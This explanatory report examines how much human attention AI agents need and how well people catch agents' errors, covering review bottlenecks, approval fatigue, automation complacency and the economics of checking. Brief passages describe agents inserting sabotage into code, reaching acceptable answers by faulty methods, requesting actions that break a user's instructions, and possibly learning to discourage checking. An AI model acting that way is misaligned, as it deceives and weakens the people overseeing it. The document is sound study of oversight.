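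Anthropic also has a stake in the result. It published the study while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a bottleneck in human attention implies that its agents could do more than customers currently ask of them. Two outside researchers took part, which helps, but the logs belong to the company and other researchers can't easily check them.

Anthropic's research on Claude Code reports that outside users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the Jellyfish data. There, even users who reached four or more sessions at once were active for a median of 32.5 hours in a month. The two figures describe different people, and one is a mean and the other a median. Jellyfish also left out agents that were open but waiting, which Anthropic may not have done. If Anthropic's 20 hours included waiting, and agents waited 80% of the time as they do among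 its own staff, the agents would have worked for only 4 of those hours.

### Managers and people who watch machines all day

There is little evidence on how much time managers in particular spend overseeing automated work. Glean's averages combine all digital workers. Business Today reports that code commits by Anthropic's managers doubled, and that about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, but neither finding measures oversight time. The extra commits suggest that managers now direct agents themselves, which may leave them with more work to check and less time to check it.

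Surveys of employees probably miss some of the time managers spend on oversight. If a manager spends 20 minutes a day checking the AI-assisted work of each of five staff, that adds more than eight hours a week to the time the staff have already spent checking it. Session logs would miss this time too, because they link each session to the person who started it. The distinction between managers and other staff is also becoming less useful. Engineers at Anthropic told researchers that they were becoming managers of agents, according to TechRadar, and most of them have no managerial title.

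Oversight time is easier to measure in jobs that consist entirely of supervising machines, because staff rosters record the hours. Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, which adds up to 1,680 hours a day, or about 34 minutes for each of its 3,000 cars. This counts all paid time, including time spent waiting for questions, so it exceeds the time assistants spend helping cars.

The difference between being on duty and being busy matters even more for people who watch factory lines, alarm panels or software robots, which are programs that repeat a clerk's routine steps. If an alarm operator works an eight-hour shift and responds to six alarms that take five minutes each, monitoring takes eight hours when measured by time on duty but 30 minutes when measured by time spent responding.

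The time monitoring takes depends on whether the operator can do other work. If the operator has to keep watching the panel, monitoring takes eight hours. If an alarm can call the operator away from other work, it takes 30 minutes plus the time lost to each interruption. Most software agents can send a message when they stop, so their users can work on something else in the meantime. But a user who has to catch an agent's mistake while it is still happening has to keep watching.

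The two measures also change differently when a firm adds machines. If the firm adds a second panel, the same operator can cover both in one eight-hour shift, so attendance per panel falls by half. The number of alarms may double, which would raise the time spent responding from 30 minutes to an hour. A study that counted attendance would find that monitoring takes less time per panel as panels are added, while a study that counted responses would find that total monitoring time grows in proportion to the number of panels. Both could be correct until the operator is too busy to answer every alarm in time.

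### Why oversight time is hard to measure

Different records would show different times for the same check. For example, an agent might finish a sales summary at 10:00 while its user is in a meeting until 10:30. The user opens the summary at 10:35, reads it for four minutes and sends a correction at 10:39. The session log would show 39 minutes of waiting. Software that tracks which window is open, like the kind Murty and colleagues used, would record four minutes of reading. The calendar would show a half-hour meeting with no connection to the agent. If the user were asked in a survey months later how many hours a week they spend supervising AI, the answer would be a guess, influenced by how annoying they found the summaries.

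The open window is the closest of these records to the time the user spent, but it leaves out the minute the user spent thinking about the figures on the way back from the meeting. It also doesn't show whether the user read the summary to check it or to learn what it said, and people often do both at once. If the user had read it during the meeting, as some employees in Ranganathan and Ye's study did while their agents ran, adding meeting time to supervision time would count the same four minutes twice.

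Measuring the extra work that AI creates also requires knowing how long people would otherwise spend briefing colleagues and checking their own spreadsheets. If a worker spends two hours explaining tasks to an AI and would otherwise have spent one hour explaining them to an assistant, automation added only one hour. Glean's figure of 6.4 hours includes the time that people would have spent anyway, so it overstates the extra work, even if everyone remembered correctly.

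Low reported oversight can also mean either that tools rarely need help or that people have stopped checking them. In Glean's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. These workers may report few hours of supervision because they skip it. A company that told its managers to cut botsitting by half could reach the target the same way, and the drop would look like an improvement in the survey results.

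A better study would record which windows people have open, choose some checks at random and ask people straight afterwards whether they were checking the output, repairing it or simply using it. It would also record later corrections, to count the repairs that result from skipped checks. If the researchers repeated this as the same people took on more tools, they could estimate how much time each additional tool adds and whether that amount rises or falls. The figures below can't be used to estimate this. The minutes per Waymo car come from the staffing calculation above.

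| Measure | Population | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botsitting | 6,000 digital workers in the US, UK and Australia (Glean) | Survey, from memory | 6.4 hours a week |
| Supervising AI output | The same workers | Survey, from memory | 2.2 hours a week |
| Agent hours compared with employees' hours | Anthropic staff, August 2026 | Usage logs, with 40-hour weeks assumed for people | 6 to 1 |
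| Time agents spend waiting for a person | Interactive sessions at Anthropic | Session logs | About 80% of elapsed time |
| Meta-work | Interactive sessions at Anthropic, autumn 2025 to spring 2026 | Share of sessions | From 10% to 22% |
| Time needed to read all agent output | Anthropic departments | Calculation from the amount of text | 12 to 424 hours a week |
| Work moved from doing tasks to managing Claude | Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Survey | 20% of employees |
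| Time in meetings | Median Anthropic employee | Comparison with a year earlier | Up 20% |
| Remote assistants' time on duty | Waymo's fleet, February 2026 | Calculation from staffing figures | About 34 minutes per car per day |

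## What happens when software is written faster than people can review it?

Teams keep merging the code, but people read a smaller share of it. That happened at the company with the most detailed records, where output doubled and the usual signs of faulty code did not get worse. Among a much larger group of developers, AI raised the amount of code far more than the number of finished versions. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from slow review.

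Software is a better test of the attention argument than most office work because nearly every step leaves a dated record. A developer or an agent writes code and saves it in small units called commits. When the change is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review it. They can comment, ask for corrections or approve it. Someone then merges the change, adding it to the main copy of the code. The team periodically packages its merged changes into a release, a numbered version that people can install. If a change is faulty, the team can revert it by undoing it with another change.

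### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company with several hundred engineers told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied its records but took no part in the analysis. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

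Not all of that increase came from AI, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they first used an AI tool, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the target itself. Their main estimate is that AI increased a developer's pull requests by 46%. Starting to use AI accounts for a gain of about 12%, and the rest built up as people kept using it.

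The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither figure is statistically firm. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the most productive people may simply have used it more.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that the target did not lead people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while new features rose 2.1-fold. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they cannot tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

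The researchers describe their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company set no limit on AI spending, which reached $856 per developer per month for Claude Code alone. It also had many new repositories, where teams store their code. AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. But the upper bound applies to the gain in output, and reviewers elsewhere might be under at least as much strain. A company with older code might gain fewer pull requests but need longer to check each one.

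### What reviewers did

Developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table converts the shares into numbers of pull requests for every 100 that developers opened in early 2025, because the shares alone don't show how much the amounts changed.

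| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many as before, and the median stayed at roughly three a month, as would be expected if each person has a fixed amount of careful attention. Almost all the additional pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review, and the number with no human review rose ninefold.

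An approval without a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code. The reviewer may have read a good change closely and had nothing to add, or may have approved it unread out of approval fatigue.

### How long review takes

He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, those the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. They drew about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of correction. The company decided which pull requests got the label, so the labelled ones may have differed in ways the comparison misses, such as difficulty.

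Waiting times across the company peaked in 2025, when one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. The figure dropped in early 2026 because more pull requests were merged without a written comment. Among those with a written comment, one in ten took more than about 63 hours before the rise, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a similar strain, stating that as staff produced more code, "human code review has become a new bottleneck". Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it gives no review times or queue lengths. It also reports that its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. Choosing among them also takes attention, and more code reviewers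 would not help with that.

### Did quality hold up?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Quality may have held up because human review caught few faults that automated review and tests would have missed, or the faults may take longer to appear than the study could observe.

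The number of pull requests grew by about 9% a month, which makes it hard to see a rise in faults that take time to notice. If a team takes two months to notice a bad change, the changes it reverts this month come from a month with about a sixth fewer pull requests. Reverts could then stay a steady share of each month's pull requests even if the rate of bad changes had risen by nearly a fifth. Teams may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, which a count of reverts would miss.

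He and colleagues looked for such repairs by checking whether an author opened a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks. Authors did so more often after merging AI-written code, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more work overall. The check misses faults that a colleague fixed or that took more than two weeks to surface.

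Some costs would not show up as faults. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, so a team that reads less of it may struggle to change it a year later. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and the difficulty of maintaining code.

To separate the two explanations, a company could follow every merged change for a year and link it to later incidents and to repairs by anyone. It could also pick, at random, some changes that would otherwise skip human review and have experienced engineers read them thoroughly. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed changes would not be enough, because teams probably send their riskiest work to human reviewers. If the engineers found few serious faults, skipping review had done little harm, but if they found many, the revert rate had stayed flat because faults were slow to surface.

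### From code to releases

The study by He and colleagues stops at the merge because they had no release records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers through to release, using public activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which work while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which return a finished pull request. The combined effects of all three were increases of 180% in commits, 50% in the number of projects a developer worked on, and 30% in releases.

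Demirer and colleagues matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A match from the same year might have been using AI without the researchers knowing, which would have hidden part of the effect. But with this method, any other difference between the two years counts as an effect of AI. Developers also tend to adopt tools when they are busy, which could inflate the estimate. To gauge the size of these biases, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a packaging tool without AI. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it, far less than the 109% for interactive agents.

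The 180% and 30% figures are sums of separate estimates, partly for different groups of developers in different years. Results for a single kind of tool are easier to interpret. The table gives the rise in each measure about five to seven months after adoption. The middle column is calculated from a model of software production.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, predicted by the model | Interactive agents |
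|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model treats each measure as a stage that combines the output of the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor G, output at the next grows by:

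G_next = (0.75·G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and the exponent of −3 follows from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily more code can replace human effort at the next stage, and a value of 0.25 means that it hardly can. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the number of files should grow by a factor of 1.54, close to the measured 1.51. The formula never gives more than 1.59, however large G becomes, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59% unless people put more effort into that stage.

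The model fits well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two main parameters to match these same figures. The model describes how the gain shrinks but does not establish why. Its "human effort" includes design and coordination as well as review, and the researchers did not measure review time.

The release figures have weaknesses of their own. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks may put twice as much into each one without changing the count. The estimate also leaves out developers who had published no release in the eleven weeks before adoption, which was most of them, so it misses anyone whom AI helped to publish for the first time. The result varies by tool, with releases rising by 29% among adopters of Claude Code and hardly at all among adopters of the other two products measured.

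### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser also increased sharply. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads on Google's stores and by the number of ratings on Apple's, did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

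These apps passed whatever review their makers gave them and still found few users. Faster review would therefore not have made them more useful, although better review might have improved some or stopped their release. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were worse or whether people had no time to discover them. If people lacked the time, the limit was customers' attention rather than reviewers'.

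### An older trial and what followed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and were randomly assigned tasks on which they could use AI. They were 19% slower with it. The guide for labelling their screen recordings had separate labels for waiting for the AI, reading its suggestions and cleaning up its code, all of which take attention.

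The result of METR's 2025 trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used AI models from early that year. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated that AI had roughly doubled their productivity, according to a 2026 note by METR researcher Thomas Kwa. METR could not repeat the randomized trial because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. Self-reports are weak evidence, since developers in the 2025 trial wrongly believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

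Kwa also estimates that coding agents have raised the output of Anthropic's researchers about 2.5-fold, given that they merge eight times as much code. He stresses that this is his own view and that colleagues disagree. His reasoning implies an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and a researcher's other work, twice the figure of Demirer and colleagues, though the two numbers measure different things. Demirer and colleagues also hold human effort at later stages fixed, while Kwa assumes that people who save time on coding spend it on something else. This difference matters for attention because if developers use the saved time to review code, review becomes less of a bottleneck even if no one hires more reviewers.

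### Is review the bottleneck?

Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports a narrow version of the claim that human attention limits automated work. Careful human review grew hardly faster than the number of reviewers, and the review queue moved more slowly. But review limited output only while the company required it. After the company let more changes skip review, merges kept rising. The shortage of attention therefore limited how much code people examined, and the company accepted an unknown risk instead of lower output.

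The gap between code and releases is weaker evidence about review. Demirer and colleagues count only commits on a project's main branch, which have already passed any review the project requires before merging. That review therefore cannot explain why interactive agents raised commits by 109% but releases by only 20%. Much of the difference must come from what happens after merging or from how developers bundle releases. Many public projects also have a single developer and no formal review, so we can learn little from the data about companies that require it.

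Writing code may also be too small a part of the job for faster coding to raise output much. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that writing and testing code take about 25–35% of the work of developing software. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding and testing would then speed up the whole process by only a third to a half. The remaining work includes review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation.

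Some of the extra code may also have little value. Kwa describes colleagues who used AI to chart the links between a project's tasks, or to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. People would not have written such code by hand, and much of it may never belong in a release.

Each explanation would leave a different trace in a company's records.

| Explanation for the gap | What the records would show |
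|---|---|
| Too little review | Pull requests wait for reviewers, and releases rise when the team gets more reviewing hours |
| Low-value changes | Reviewers keep up, but few of the extra changes affect a feature that people use |
| Slow testing | Changes wait after merging, and releases rise when the team adds testing capacity |
| Slow product decisions | Finished features stay switched off until a manager decides whether to launch them |
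| Weak demand | Releases rise but use does not |

The app-store figures are consistent with weak demand or low-value products, and the queue at the company is consistent with too little review. Neither study has the data to compare these explanations, because the company study has no release records and the app-store study has no review times. A company could compare them by linking each change to its review, release and later use. Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should find out where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

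## Do people still catch errors when they have more to watch?

People usually catch a smaller share of errors when they have more work to check, but the number of tools may not be the main cause. They also miss more when they have been watching for a long time, when the system is nearly always right, and when they have just approved dozens of harmless requests. The company records that He and colleagues analysed couldn't show how many faults a careful reader would have found. Experiments can measure this because the researchers plant the faults and know how many there are.

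Three mechanisms can make checking worse:

- Vigilance decrement: people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, even if they have only one thing to watch.
- Automation complacency: people check a system too little because it is usually right.
- Approval fatigue: people approve requests without reading them after many routine approvals.

Each can occur without the others. Rest should help someone who has stared at a screen for three hours, but a well-rested person may still trust a reliable system too much.

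### Long watches

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals on long patrols. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps, one a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. The double steps came twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals. The volunteers missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline mostly disappeared.

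Each volunteer watched a single clock, so the decline wasn't caused by having more things to watch. The task was also easier than judging an agent's work, because anyone looking at the pointer at the right moment could see the double step. Mackworth's result applies most directly to people who have to watch an agent while it runs for mistakes it doesn't report.

### Systems that are usually right

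*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of automated and decision-support systems and found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices. *The supervision paradox* (2026), a weekly article on working with AI, quotes the review's conclusion that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice".

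In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did a tracking task and managed a simulated aircraft's fuel while software watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The software occasionally missed a fault, which the person had to catch. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer of these faults than people whose software alternated between high and low reliability. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught most of the missed faults with either kind of software.

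Professional pilots make the same kind of mistake. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, flight-simulator studies recorded error rates of around 55% when automation missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt, even though the pilots could have checked the information that exposed it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes automation bias, which is following wrong advice, from complacency, which is failing to act because the system gave no advice. People overseeing an agent risk automation bias when it reports a wrong total, and complacency when it skips a step without mentioning it.

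The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* seem to have relaxed very quickly. Each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two, the agent's code was wrong but passed the visible tests, and in two others the tests failed and a comment pointed to the fault. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the exact figures mean little, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. People who often gave agents long jobs did no better than those who rarely did, which fits the claim that practice alone doesn't cure complacency.

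### Approving by habit

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, which makes the user responsible for stopping a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well this works. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

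The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for few of the failures. If every tester had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Most testers would probably have approved the command even if it had been one of the first they saw. They may not have read it, or may have read it and assumed the agent had a good reason.

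The test probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they worked in a test environment and had little to lose by clicking yes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison between early and late prompts is between different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts before seeing it may simply have been people who approve things more quickly. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to show that human review works badly.

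Anthropic's usage records also show that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent proposes. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. People also reject plans just because they prefer a different approach.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, with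 some reports in both groups. A prompt to run a script named "setup" looks routine but can authorize any code inside it. Some users turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. A study of how carefully people read prompts would miss these users, who no longer checked individual actions at all.

AI companies acknowledge this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in responses to a US government consultation, both Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that agents should pass only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the weakness by wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

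### Alerts in hospitals

Doctors had this problem long before AI agents, because prescribing software warns them about allergies, doses and drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of those overrides were right, since the software often warned about risks that didn't matter for the patient. So a high override rate, like Anthropic's 97% approval rate, doesn't show how many important warnings people missed.

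Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking how often people overrule agents, and cite a 2017 study of alert fatigue by Jessica Ancker and colleagues. Ancker's team found that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer when a larger share of the reminders were repeats. But the team found no effect of workload itself, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to a new alert over time.

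If the same is true of agents, a run of nearly identical requests would harm checking more than a heavy workload would. A firm could then improve checking by cutting the repeated requests, without hiring anyone. Permission prompts differ from reminders, however, because an agent stops until someone answers, whereas a clinician can ignore a reminder and carry on.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

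Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people who only supervise a process may also lose the skills they need to take it over. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the process and step in if it goes wrong. Studies had found that an experienced operator could move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one made it swing back and forth around the target. Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner.

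The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge points out, in a passage reprinted in Inner Airmanship's *isnt it ironic dont you think* (2018), that this requires unusual actions and therefore more skill than normal running. Reliable automation makes the task even harder because the operator gets less practice between failures.

Bainbridge had evidence that experienced operators perform better, but relied mostly on reasoning to claim that monitoring turns them back into beginners. Recent evidence has the same gap. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginner Python programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Skill in the work seems to help people check it, although the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. It can't show whether using agents erodes that skill. One of the 12 people interviewed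 beforehand described their coding as "getting rusty", but a proper test would have to follow people for years.

### The same argument for AI agents

Mitchell and her co-authors apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They point out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve work too easily, developers train agents on those approvals, the agents learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users then check even less. This is a position paper with no new experiments, and the feedback loop is its least tested part.

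In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh draw on their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them, and because that fly happened to be typical, the result fell within the accepted range. The scientists counted the task as a success until they went back over the steps.

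Checking the answer for longer would not have exposed this fault, because the answer was acceptable. Finding it required reading the agent's record of its work, and such records can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute would take about 29 minutes.

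The two papers support some of their claims much better than others.

| Claim | Paper | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can reach an acceptable result by an unacceptable method | Passi and Singh | Their own fieldwork in one laboratory |
| Developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do | Mitchell and colleagues | Interviews with developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues |
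| Using AI weakens the thinking that oversight needs | Mitchell and colleagues | Other researchers' studies, including brain recordings of people writing essays |
| Agents learn from careless approvals to discourage checking | Mitchell and colleagues | Argument |
| Very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones | Passi and Singh | Argument, which fits the experiments on complacency |

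The brain recordings are weak support because they come from people writing essays with AI, which is a different activity from checking an agent. The papers also aren't independent, since Samir Passi co-wrote both of them and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues.

Mitchell and her co-authors give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorize. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorize well. The second reply, that agents are changing faster than people can adjust, is more persuasive because users have to relearn which mistakes to expect with each new model.

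### What improves checking

Better displays can help a lot. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent earlier copied raw invoice rows into a file, and it now asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step.

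Each volunteer saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions, of which six involved a request that broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
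| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers made fewer than half as many unsafe approvals with the last display as with the short description, but they could handle only about 110 requests an hour instead of about 220. This supports the premise that errors increase when each output gets less attention. The comparison between the log and the last display counts slightly against it, since people were faster with the last display and seemed to make fewer mistakes, though both showed the same facts. That difference in mistakes could be due to chance, as there were only 20 people in each group.

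Checking faster doesn't always make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the usual step-by-step record of an agent's work. A new interface helped them find errors sooner and made them more confident, but hardly more accurate. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor warned them about it.

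Feedback looks more promising. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Every participant got feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, so spending longer on the other tasks would not necessarily have helped.

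Operators can also stay alert by doing some of the work themselves. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent complacency. This would also give people some of the practice that Bainbridge thought they would lose. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for this reason, along with breaks and rotation between tasks.

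Another suggestion is to plant known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them. This would let a firm estimate how much its reviewers miss, which it can't do from hours of review or approval rates. But managers could use the results to judge staff, and reviewers might learn to look only for the kinds of error the firm plants.

### Too many tools, too much output or too few errors?

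None of these experiments varied the number of agents while counting the errors people caught. Long and colleagues came closest. They built a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents and tested it with 16 people on short tasks. With the dashboard, participants ran an average of one more agent at their busiest and finished tasks at a 63% higher rate. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. Finishing more tasks doesn't show that they checked the extra agent's work as closely as the others'.

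The effect of volume is clearer, at least when the outputs are alike. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and Ancker's clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more. This can happen with a single tool, because one agent that asks 50 times can tire its user as much as five that ask ten times each.

How rare errors are probably matters more. In Hossain's study, half the requests were unsafe, and volunteers with the barest display stopped 45% of the unsafe ones. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session and stopped 13.6% of these commands. The tasks and the people differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of rarity, but it is what we would expect if people look harder after finding errors recently. The 1993 experiment suggests that a steadily reliable system harms error detection most when its supervisor is also busy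 with something else. Adding tools gives the supervisor more to do, and improving them makes errors rarer, so a firm that does both should expect its staff to catch a smaller share of errors.

People can catch a smaller share of errors and still end up accepting better work. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 outputs and its user catches six, so four get through. A better agent makes one mistake per 100 outputs, and its user relaxes and catches only a tenth of them, so 0.9 mistakes per 100 outputs get through. But if the better agent also leads the user to accept ten times as many outputs, nine mistakes get through instead of four. The damage then depends on how serious those mistakes are.

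## When does it pay to leave automated work unchecked?

It pays to leave an output unchecked when a check would cost more than the damage it is expected to prevent. This can be true even when the errors cost a lot in total. But the person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the damage, and so may skip checks that are worth making.

### The rule for one output

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if:

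p·d·L > c

Suppose a check takes six minutes of someone who costs $50 an hour, so each check costs $5. The check finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $500. Checking a wrong output therefore saves $400 on average, so the break-even error rate is 5/400, or 1.25%.

A firm that loses a lot of money to errors isn't necessarily checking too little. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, each error costs $500, and a $5 check catches 80% of errors, then each check saves only $4 on average. A firm with 10,000 outputs should therefore skip the checks and accept about 100 errors, which cost $50,000. Checking everything would cost $50,000 in staff time, plus $10,000 for the 20 errors that still got through.

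The firm can also check less thoroughly. If a quick glance costs $1 and finds 40% of errors, it saves $2 in expected losses per output at the same 1% error rate. A full check would cost $4 more and save only another $2. The firm therefore does best to glance at every output and fully check none, which lowers the total cost to $40,000.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a similar rule into a model of a worker who decides how hard to check. The model subtracts the cost of redoing a faulty task from the value of finding the error, and allows for the chance that the redone task is also wrong. If redoing the task costs $60 and works 90% of the time, finding a $500 error is worth $390, and the break-even error rate rises to 1.6%.

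The cost of a check also depends on what else the person could be doing. In the earlier example of someone overseeing 19 tools, an extra hour of attention was worth 1.22 hours of work. That raises the cost of the $5 check to $6.10 and the break-even rate to about 1.5%, so people who have run out of time should accept more errors than people with time to spare.

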